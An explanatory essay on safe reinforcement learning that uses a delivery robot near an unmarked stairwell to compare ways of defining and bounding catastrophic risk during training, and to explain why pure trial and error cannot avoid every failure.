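# Safe reinforcement learning: avoiding catastrophic states while the agent is still learning

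## Reinforcement learning and safety during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by trying actions and observing the results, without being given correct answers. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. Engineers have applied the approach to board games, traffic signals, energy management, driving and robots, but Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) observed in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most of these applications were simulations that did not consider safety.

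Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some of the actions the agent might try can do real damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise reward where it is important to perform reasonably well or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The distinction between learning and deployment matters because a robot that is safe when deployed can still have crashed hundreds of times during training. The harms at issue here are catastrophes, outcomes so bad, usually because nobody can undo them, that they should not happen even once, including during training.

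### A delivery robot and an unmarked stairwell

For example, a wheeled robot might carry parcels from the mail room of an office building to a desk at the far end of the same floor. An open stairwell lies between the two. It has no barrier and isn't on any map the robot has, and the robot's sensors track the robot's position but don't detect the drop. If the robot rolls over the edge, it falls and breaks.

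If we divide the floor into squares, the *state*, which describes the situation at one moment, is the square the robot occupies. An *action* is a move of one square north, south, east or west. Each action brings a reward and leads to a next state, though chance can affect which one because a wheel may slip. The robot might get +50 for a delivery and −1 for every move, the default values in the small test environments of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In this example, its designers also add −100 for a fall. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in every state. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

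The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery ten moves away contributes 50 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 45. With γ = 0.9, it contributes about 17. Discounting also reduces the penalty for future harm. With γ = 0.9, a fall ten moves away contributes about −35 instead of −100.

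A *value function* gives the expected return. V(s) is the return the robot can expect from state s if it follows a given policy from there on, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. If the robot had accurate Q-values for the best policy, choosing would be easy: take the action with the highest one. It starts without them and has to build them up from its own trips. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, makes one correction after every move:

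Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the robot ends up in, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and the old estimate. If every entry starts at zero and α is 0.5, the first time the robot drives east over the edge, the entry for that move drops from 0 to −50, and from then on the robot makes the move only by accident. But before the fall, the entry was 0, the same as for any untried move into a harmless corridor. Early in training, the fatal move can even be the highest-rated action on the square next to the stairwell. The moves the robot has already tried are rated lower because each ordinary move loses a point and the value of a delivery has not yet spread back through the table.

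To find good routes, the robot has to *explore*, taking actions that do not look best on current estimates. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration: with probability ε (epsilon) the robot picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q-value. García and Fernández point out that most exploration rules don't factor in how dangerous an action is. Suppose the shortest route runs along the edge of the stairwell for four squares and ε is 0.1. On each of those squares the robot falls with probability 0.1 × ¼, or 2.5%, which adds up to a fall on roughly one trip in ten. The robot keeps falling at this rate even after its Q-values correctly reflect that the edge is deadly.

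One attempt at the task is an *episode*. It ends after a delivery, a fall or a fixed number of moves, and a *reset* then puts everything back to the starting position. Resetting a simulator takes no effort. With a real robot, somebody has to carry it back up the stairs after a fall, and no reset is possible if the fall has destroyed the robot or injured a person.

### Models, memory and regret

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers value-based methods, such as Q-learning, as well as policy-based and model-based methods. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly to make actions that led to a high return more likely. Like Q-learning, they are usually *model-free*, meaning they learn how good actions are without learning to predict what the actions do. *Model-based* methods learn to predict the effects of actions. According to *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement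 Learning* (2020), almost all of them use one model to predict the next state and another to predict the reward, and most train both on actual experience. The agent can then try out routes inside the model before driving them.

Models are attractive for safety because a robot with a good one could predict a fall without falling. But a model fitted only to trips on which nothing went wrong may well predict that the floor continues where it actually drops away. García and Fernández warn that an agent exploring aggressively to build an accurate model can reach a catastrophic state in the process. They still call models a key ingredient for the field, because a model lets the agent predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

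Many agents also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) on which they train repeatedly. In *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*, Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021) found that training a single Q-function on such a buffer often worked better than the other ways of implementing their algorithm. Reuse matters more where falls are expensive, because the robot can train on one recorded fall many times. But buffers are finite, and old transitions can be lost. One of the agents that Leike and colleagues tested kept only its latest 10,000 transitions, so with episodes of up to 100 moves, a fall could drop out of the data after another hundred episodes.

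*Regret* measures what the learning itself costs. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, sₖ the state in which that episode starts and V* the value under the best possible policy, then after K episodes

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ)].

Regret is the total reward the agent has lost by using its own policies instead of the optimal one. Some analyses replace the optimal policy with a different reference, such as a human teacher's policy. The usual aim, as in *Adaptive Discretization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is to show that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average loss per episode then shrinks to zero, which *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) treats as the mark of a reasonable algorithm.

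Regret is a stricter measure than the quality of the final policy because it counts early trips, but it can still allow repeated catastrophes. Suppose the robot's policy sends it over the edge on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It falls 100 times in the first 10,000 trips and 1,000 times in the first million, so the loss per trip tends to zero even though the falls never stop. Theorists work hard to prove guarantees of roughly this kind. The main result of Lazić and colleagues, for example, tightens a bound on regret from the order of T^(3/4) to the order of √T, where T is the number of steps. The formula above also assumes that every episode starts afresh, so a fall on trip 4 causes a loss only on that trip. Without a reset, the robot would lose every later delivery too.

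### A safe final policy and safe learning

The robot runs policies π₁, π₂, …, πₖ, in order from the first trip to the last. A *safe final policy* requires only that πₖ be safe, while *safety during learning* requires every policy to be safe, including π₁, which the robot runs when it has the least data.

If the engineers let the robot make 1,000 trips along the edge route with ε at 0.1, it will fall about a hundred times by the estimate above. If they then switch exploration off, the finished policy makes no random moves and, as long as no wheel slips, never drives into the stairwell. Testing only the finished robot would therefore not reveal the falls during training. Conversely, a robot may get through training undamaged because a colleague stood in front of the stairwell, then roll into it on its first day alone.

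*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, illustrates the gap between what an algorithm learns and how it behaves while learning with an agent that crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning finds the values of the optimal route, which runs right along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off because of its random moves. Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum in the update rule with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. Its estimates therefore account for the agent's random moves, so it assigns low values to the squares by the edge and settles on a longer path away from the cliff. It performs better than Q-learning during training, even though Q-learning learns the better route. However, Sarsa doesn't solve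 the safety problem, because it learns to avoid the edge only from falls that have already happened, and its detour disappears as ε shrinks towards zero.

Leike and colleagues measured the same gap with neural-network agents. In their island environment, a robot must reach a goal without entering the water, which breaks it and ends the episode. They trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned the task, but each entered the water more than 100 times during training. The true count may be higher, because the researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of their runs. This error rate is respectable in a simulated grid, but a physical robot would have broken each time it entered the water.

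Safety during training may not matter if the agent learns in a simulator. García and Fernández acknowledge that someone who only wants a safe final policy has little reason, as far as safety goes, to care how the agent explores.

### How researchers divided the problem

In their survey, García and Fernández divided methods into two groups. The first group changes *what the agent optimises*. Instead of maximising expected return, the robot might maximise its worst-case return, subtract a penalty for risk, or maximise reward while keeping expected harm under a limit (the constrained Markov decision process). The second group keeps the objective and changes *how the agent explores*. The robot might start from recorded trips by a human driver, ask a teacher when it reaches unfamiliar squares, or use a learned measure of risk to guide its choice of actions. García and Fernández admit that the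 boundary is not sharp, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

The division is useful because it lines up with the two demands. According to the survey, most methods that change the objective are designed to produce a safe final policy and do little to make exploration safe during training. Constrained methods are a partial exception, since they confine exploration to the region that satisfies the constraints. Learned measures of risk can be unreliable early in training. One method in the survey, by Geibel and Wysotzki, estimates the probability that the agent will end in an error state such as a helicopter crash, but the agent has to visit error states repeatedly before the estimate is accurate. A teacher can help from the first step, but methods that call the teacher usually assess danger from the current state alone, and once that state is dangerous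 it may be too late to react.

The phrase "safe exploration" appeared in paper titles in 2008 and 2012, before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced it to a wider audience. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published the paper in June 2016. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) announced it as a joint effort of scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper covers five problems and describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of them.

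They added two worries to the case against random exploration. The first is that some algorithms, such as R-max, explore by assuming that whatever they have not tried will have the best outcome. The delivery robot would then rate the unvisited stairwell as one of the best places on the floor to go. The second is that an agent that follows one coherent plan for a long time may do more harm than one that moves randomly, because a bad plan takes it further than random moves would.

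In practice, designers at the time hard-coded rules to avoid catastrophic states. A learning helicopter, for instance, can have a fixed rule that overrides its policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* accepts that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubts that it would work for a power grid or a rescue operation. It would not protect the delivery robot either, because its designers don't know about the stairwell. The paper is still hopeful that an agent can learn about a harm without always having to suffer it. For example, a person needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger.

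To survive its own training, the robot needs a method that estimates the risk of a move before making it. At the start, that estimate cannot come from the robot's own falls. García and Fernández hold that some outside knowledge is unavoidable in high-risk settings, and a formal argument supports this claim. The estimate also has to change what the robot does. In the island environment, the agents received their distance from the nearest water at every step, but neither algorithm could use a safety constraint, so both ignored this information. Finally, the robot has to use experience to improve its risk estimate as well as its route. A fixed rule would keep it out of harmless corridors permanently and would not protect it from hazards the rule left out. Improving the estimate is difficult because the better the robot gets at staying away from the edge, the less data it collects about where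 the edge is.

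## What counts as catastrophic risk in a sequence of decisions

Before the delivery robot can estimate the risk of a move, someone has to choose how to measure risk. The choice matters because a policy can keep average harm within a limit and still wreck the robot regularly. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk.

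### The chance of ever reaching an error state

The most direct approach is to mark some states as errors and ask how likely the agent is to reach one. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write Φ for the set of error states and define the risk of a policy π from a state x as

ρ^π(x) = P(sₜ ∈ Φ for some t | s₀ = x).

For the delivery robot, Φ is the stairwell, and the risk ρ from the mail room is the chance that a trip starting there ends in a fall. Geibel and Wysotzki look for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk stays at or below a threshold ω set by the user.

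Geibel and Wysotzki deliberately keep risk separate from reward. Their example is a chemical plant where the reward measures yield and too much pressure can cause an explosion. A large negative reward for exploding would usually steer the policy away from it, but the resulting value would not show how likely an explosion still was. The delivery robot has the same problem. With a penalty of −100, a 1% chance of falling lowers the expected return by one point, the same as one extra move. Measuring the variance of the return doesn't help either. They found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible.

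The probability ρ can also be written as an expected *cost*, where cost is a signal separate from reward that records harm. If entering an error state has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else has a cost of 0, then the total cost of an episode is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is ρ.

This only works without discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99, a catastrophe 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a policy certain to end in catastrophe at step 500 would pass a 1% limit on discounted risk. Geibel and Wysotzki sometimes use discounted risk for learning because it makes their algorithm more stable, but suggest checking the undiscounted risk against the threshold.

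Even without discounting, ρ counts all errors as equally bad. It also covers only one episode, so a threshold of 1% per trip still permits about ten falls in 1,000 trips.

### Limits on expected cost

The most common formulation in the field is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), for which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book. The agent solves

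maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the limit. Costs can have any size, so a scratch can count for less than a fall. Wachi and colleagues explain the popularity of this form by its resemblance to the ordinary objective. Expected cost is a value function just like expected return, so most of the existing machinery for learning values carries over.

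If an episode continues after a violation, the expected cost is the expected number of visits to bad states. The chance of at least one visit can never exceed this number, so limiting it to 0.01 guarantees a chance of at most 1%. But a low chance of a visit does not guarantee a low expected number of visits. A robot that drives into a puddle on 1% of its trips and sits there for 100 steps has an expected count of 1, although it stays dry on 99% of its trips. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out that limiting the expected count is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a visit, and they extend a training method so that it can limit the probability directly.

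A more serious weakness for catastrophes is that the constraint applies only to the mean cost. Suppose policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 1 per episode, so the constraint does not distinguish between them.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
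| Share of episodes with any cost | 100% | 1% |
| Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 10 |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

If a cost of 1 is a scuffed wheel and a cost of 100 is a fall down the stairs, most people would choose policy A. A CMDP can't distinguish the two policies, and policy B looks better if we count the episodes with any cost. Policy A's advantage shows only in the worst episodes. In the worst 1%, policy B's cost is 100 times policy A's.

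An agent that exploits a limit on the mean can produce this kind of spread by itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a tiny environment in which the agent can go left, gaining one point of reward and one of damage each time, or go right and stop. If expected damage can't exceed 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. About one episode in six ends with no damage, and about 13% end with more than twice the limit. If the limit must hold in every episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times and stops.

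### The mean of the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it as

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where C is the total cost of an episode and F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes does not exceed. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, one sorts the costs and averages the ten highest. In their example, a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean is 10, comfortably within a limit of 25, but its CVaR at 10% is 100.

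Tetteh and Fleming also compared the mean with the average of the worst tenth of episodes in practice. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, in nine combinations of algorithm and task, with a limit of 25. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations the mean was also over the limit, so these figures don't only reflect the effect of limiting the mean. In the ninth, which is the clearest case, constrained policy optimization brought the mean down to 19, but the worst tenth still averaged 139. Each result comes from one to four training runs.

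A related measure, *value at risk*, concerns how often the cost exceeds a limit but not by how much. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CVaR as a conservative bound on value at risk. If the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes is no more than 25, then at most 10% of episodes can have a cost above 25.

CVaR is useful where harms vary in size. If every catastrophe has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, CVaR at level α is just the probability of catastrophe divided by α (as long as that probability is below α), so it adds no information. Depending on α, a limit on CVaR can also allow policies that lead to catastrophe. Policy B has a CVaR of only 10 at the 10% level, so it would pass a limit of 25 despite its falls.

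Measuring risk over a smaller share of the worst outcomes captures such events but leaves little data. At the 1% level, 100 test episodes provide one observation. *BCPPO* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where rare events leave some cost estimates with little data. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes, for these very small shares.

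### A limit at every step, and zero cost

Some requirements don't lend themselves to averaging over an episode. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only once the glass is on a stable surface. A *state-wise* constraint puts a limit w on each transition:

c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w for every t.

A high cost later in an episode is not allowed, even if earlier costs were low. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that meet this condition only in the final policy from methods that meet it throughout training.

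A constraint can also limit the total cost of every episode. *Saute RL* (2022) requires the accumulated cost to stay within the limit with probability 1 and notes that this is much stronger than limiting the mean or the CVaR. Wachi and colleagues show that such a constraint is equivalent to a limit at every step if the agent tracks its remaining budget. The agent starts with the full budget and subtracts each cost as it occurs, and no cost may exceed what remains.

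The strictest version sets the limit to zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, require that

P(c(sₜ) > 0 for some t) = 0.

Most of the disagreements above disappear when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so if their mean is zero, the chance of any cost is zero and so is the CVaR at every level, with or without discounting.

However, a zero limit may be impossible to meet. If the robot's wheels occasionally slip and every route passes the stairwell, the robot can avoid all risk only by staying in the mail room. A limit at each step can also fail to prevent harm, because the cost usually registers only when the harm becomes visible. The robot can therefore comply at every step until it is too late.

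### Danger states and points of no return

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. If hard braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 31 metres to stop, so the decisive error was to keep driving at full speed once it was 31 metres from the curb. At ten decisions per second, that error came about 14 decisions before the crash, but a cost signal that records only collisions stays at zero until the car hits the curb.

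The car was at a *point of no return*, a state that is not yet catastrophic but from which no policy can avoid catastrophe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself unsafe but every possible sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses the opposite concept, a *viable* state, from which some policy can stay safe forever. Both definitions suit a world without chance. When chance affects outcomes, a point of no return is a state from which every policy has a risk ρ of 1. Other states are intermediate, such as one from which even the best policy fails nine times in ten.

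*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that many engineers call a state safe if no failure has occurred yet. By that definition, a robot that has stumbled too far to recover is safe until it hits the floor. Engineers can easily list the failures themselves, such as a robot lying on the ground or a crashed car. Identifying the earlier states from which failure is unavoidable is much harder because it depends on everything the agent could still do.

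A *danger state* is a state from which the agent can reach a catastrophic state within a few steps. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) call a state dangerous if the shortest path from it to a catastrophic state has fewer than a chosen number of steps, k. The agent need not take that path. The square beside the stairwell is a danger state for the delivery robot because one move east would be fatal, but it is not a point of no return because the robot can still turn round. If the floor by the stairs were a polished ramp too steep for the wheels to grip, the top of the ramp would be a point of no return.

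The right value of k depends on how long before a catastrophe the decisive errors occur. Lipton and colleagues trained a model to predict danger and found that it didn't seem to help when k was too small, because it then flagged only states from which catastrophe was inevitable. In the example of the speeding car, a warning that covers the last five decisions begins about 11 metres from the curb, some 20 metres after the last chance to brake.

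Some methods avoid this by assuming that harm follows quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* assumes a fixed horizon within which every irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one. An agent that plans at least that far ahead with an accurate model can then recognize an irrecoverable state before entering it. The assumption is reasonable for cars and walking robots, which crash or fall within seconds of entering such a state. It fails if a wheeled robot cracks an axle on a doorstep and the axle will break at some unpredictable time over the next month.

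### Being able to return

All of these definitions require a list of bad states or costs. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead defines safety by whether the agent can get back to where it started, which requires no such list. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly back after a crash.

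In their definition, an exploring policy πₒ leaves a home state s₀ and somebody recalls the agent at a time T. The policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

P(the agent gets back to s₀ | πₒ until T, then πᵣ) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. With δ = 0.99, the experimenters could end a helicopter's flight at the recall time and still expect it to land safely 99 times in 100.

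Moldovan and Abbeel use small counter-examples to rule out some simpler definitions of safety, including a list of safe states and actions that the agent must keep to. In one environment they construct, two policies begin with the same action from the same state, but one meets a safety level of 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a trap. A list can't separate the two policies because safety there depends on what the agent does next and how often.

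The agent must also know which way back will work. Suppose the robot may be in either of two buildings, and the only way back leads up in one and left in the other. Going in is unsafe because the robot doesn't know which route to take, even though one exists. The agent also can't simply average its possible models of the world, because a policy can be safe in the average model and unsafe in the candidate models themselves. Applying the correct definition is computationally hard. Even deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

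Reversibility is also an unreliable test for harm, because some irreversible steps are harmless and some harmful steps pass as reversible. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that an irreversible step is no loss if the agent can earn just as much reward afterwards. For example, a delivery robot cannot undo handing over a parcel, but delivering parcels is its task. A robot that knocks somebody over can still return to its original position in the mail room, and the test only registers the injury if the state includes the person's condition. The paper therefore reserves the word "irrecoverable" for environments in which the agent can end up in a region where the best achievable reward is lower. Under this definition, handing over the parcel is not a problem, but safety depends on the reward again, which Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to avoid.

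### Surviving the whole of learning

If a catastrophe can happen only once because it ends everything, what matters is the chance of getting through all T steps without one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The overall chance of survival is the product

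μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The steps don't need to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on having survived so far.

Small risks add up when they recur, because the chance of surviving a sequence of steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000 steps (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). For an agent with a risk of 1 in a million at each step, the chance is about 90%. Both agents would look very safe over a few hundred steps.

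An agent's risk per step can also keep falling while catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run. Suppose the risk is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. After 1,000 steps, the average risk per step is only about 0.65% and falling, but the agent's chance of having survived is 1 in 1,001. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival levels off at about one half. Plaut and colleagues therefore consider the usual regret guarantees too weak. They want the total probability of catastrophe to go to zero or, if the reference policy is itself imperfect, the gap between its survival probability and the agent's to go to zero.

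In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the goal is for the total risk accumulated over a run to approach zero as the planned length T grows. Accumulated risk can't fall during a run, so this goal compares runs of different planned lengths. An agent with a longer planned run must have a lower total risk over the whole run.

The formula does not specify when to count the loss. If μₜ refers to the visible crash, the driver who fails to brake at 31 metres gets a perfect score for that decision, and a blameless later step gets a zero. Assigning the loss to the decision that caused it requires counting the catastrophe from the moment the car passes the point of no return. Another problem is practical, since, as Plaut and colleagues note, nobody observes μₜ in the real world, only whether a catastrophe occurred.

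### Who decides what is catastrophic

In most of this work, a designer decides which states are unsafe before learning begins. In the Atari games they used, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. Sensors can apply the designer's rule automatically. In the industrial task that Geibel and Wysotzki studied, a tank enters an error state when its level or the concentration of a substance leaves a permitted range. A person who watches the agent and blocks its actions also provides a label each time they block one. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues stress that all such definitions come from outside the agent and are partly subjective, and that domain experts often have to translate them into numbers.

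If the label for catastrophic states is incomplete, every risk measure that depends on it is unreliable. Suppose the designers of the delivery robot list collisions with people but forget the stairwell. A fall down the stairs then has zero cost, so the probability of reaching a listed error state, the expected cost and the CVaR can all be zero even if the robot breaks in the fall.

Omitting an unsafe state also affects which earlier states count as safe. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the dynamics and the list of unsafe states together determine which states are irrecoverable. If the stairwell isn't on the list, the slippery ramp above it counts as safe too. More training doesn't fix this, because the agent may already have learned the list perfectly.

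The return test can catch some catastrophes that nobody listed. A robot at the bottom of the stairs can't get back to the mail room, even if nobody listed the stairwell as a hazard. But the agent must consider a fall possible before it reaches the stairs, so its model of the world has to contain the knowledge that the list of errors lacked. Somebody also still has to decide which harms to others the state description should include.

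### A small budget of failures, or none

Geibel and Wysotzki argue for a tolerated level of risk because agents can't in general avoid error states completely. They illustrate this on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent moves in an unintended direction 21% of the time. On a square next to an error state, every action carries some risk, so requiring zero risk would rule out every policy there. They set the risk threshold at 13%. The policy with the lowest risk kept all the ordinary squares within the threshold and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but pushed two squares over the threshold. Their algorithm found a policy in between that kept every square within the threshold. Moldovan and Abbeel accept a safety level below 1 for a similar reason: some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system.

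Wagner and colleagues take the opposite view. They accept a positive limit for wear or battery use, where a little more is only a little worse, but see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure. They criticise the customary limit of 25 in the Safety Gymnasium test tasks (the one Tetteh and Fleming used) as a tuning setting used in place of a safety requirement. They think a limit of zero matches what people actually want. They can require zero partly because they consider only the final deployed policy and assume that any violations during training happen in a simulator or another controlled setting.

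The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. A budget of 25 cost units per episode permits harm that will certainly occur, and Wagner and colleagues are right to reject it for catastrophes. A limit on the probability of harm permits only a chance of it, and some risk is unavoidable wherever wheels slip or inflows fluctuate. That limit should cover the whole of learning rather than restart with every episode. If engineers accept a 1% chance of losing the robot over 1,000 training trips, each trip may carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000.

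## Why trial and error cannot rule out catastrophe

A risk limit of 1 in 100,000 per trip only helps if the delivery robot can tell which moves would break it. A robot that learns only by trial and error can't find this out in advance, however good its algorithm is, and a problem with two actions is enough to prove it.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent chooses between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a high reward at every step forever, and the other to a low one. The agent cannot tell from observation which is which before it acts. The delivery robot would face this problem at two identical unmarked doors, one opening onto the corridor and the other onto the stairwell.

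Suppose the high reward is 1 per step, the low reward is 0 and the run lasts T steps. In world A the left door leads to the corridor, and in world B the right door does. The robot picks the left door with some probability p. It has no data yet, so p is the same in both worlds. Compared with a robot that already knows the building, its expected loss is

(1 − p)T in world A and pT in world B.

These losses add up to T, so every learner loses at least T/2, half of the achievable reward, in whichever world is worse for it. A robot that tosses a coin loses exactly half in both worlds, while a robot that always goes left loses nothing in world A and everything in world B. More training doesn't help, because the loss grows in proportion to T. A faster computer doesn't help either, because the robot has to choose before it has observed anything.

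Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. Theorists call such a state a *trap*. The second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped. Kosoy concludes that every algorithm has regret proportional to the length of the run in at least one of the two environments.

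The robot could also refuse to open either door, but waiting earns nothing and doesn't reveal what is behind them. Liaw and Plaut (2025) analysed this option in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Their agent has a ready-made policy that works well in familiar situations and unpredictably elsewhere. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either commits, which means running the policy, or abstains for a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations, so nearby situations have similar rewards.

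Suppose all T situations lie at a distance of T from anything familiar. The agent can't rule out either a good world, where committing always earns 1, or a bad one, where it loses LT − 1 each time. If both are equally likely, the expected loss is T/2 from never committing and at least (LT − 1)/2 from committing even once. Both losses grow linearly with T, so no algorithm can guarantee a low average regret. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should abstain every time, which keeps it safe but earns nothing.

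### One failure of every kind

Most environments contain more than one hazard, and an agent can usually try actions repeatedly. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies what an agent can learn if its only safety signal is whether damage occurred. The agent chooses among slot machines, some of which can cause damage. After each pull, it sees a 1 for damage or a 0 for no damage. It keeps a list of machines that may be safe and removes a machine as soon as it causes damage.

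With this rule, the agent never discards a safe machine and eventually finds every unsafe one. If a machine causes damage on a fraction μ of pulls, the agent needs 1/μ pulls on average to identify it, or 100 pulls for a machine that causes damage on 1% of pulls. With three such machines, the agent makes about 300 unsafe pulls and suffers damage exactly three times. Castellano and colleagues stress that the expected number of unsafe pulls stays finite however long the agent plays, but they acknowledge that a model-free agent cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

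A cleverer learning rule cannot avoid this problem, because until an action first causes damage, everything the agent has observed is equally possible in a world where that action is harmless. Until then, the agent therefore behaves the same way whether the action is harmless or dangerous. Giving the action up means losing a useful action if it is harmless, while continuing to use it eventually causes damage if it is dangerous. An agent that keeps every harmless action must therefore fail once for each dangerous one.

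If the designers tolerate a small failure rate, such as 1%, a single failure no longer shows that a machine is unacceptable. The agent has to keep pulling until it has seen enough failures to distinguish a bad machine from an acceptable one that failed by chance. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential statistical test for this, and making the test less likely to reject a good machine requires more pulls on the bad ones.

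An agent fails fewer times if hazards resemble one another. A robot with a downward-facing camera might fall down the stairs once and then recognise the drop at the loading dock. Without the camera, the robot has only its position on the floor to go by, so it would have to fall at both. Even with the camera, it would have to fall once, unless somebody had told it what a drop looks like.

This makes learning about risk circular, because the robot needs failures to train the risk estimate that should have prevented them. A model that predicts zero risk everywhere fits the record perfectly until the robot falls, and by then the harm has happened. Aray, a commenter on the Alignment Forum who worked on the Safety Gym test tasks, repeats a joke that agents trained with current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. The slot machines also make the problem look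 easier than it is, because the agent survives the damage and can use what it has learned. If a fall destroys the delivery robot, only a replacement could use the record.

### Guarantees that assume recoverable errors

Theorists have proved that many algorithms have low average regret. Those proofs are consistent with these results because they assume that the agent can recover from every mistake.

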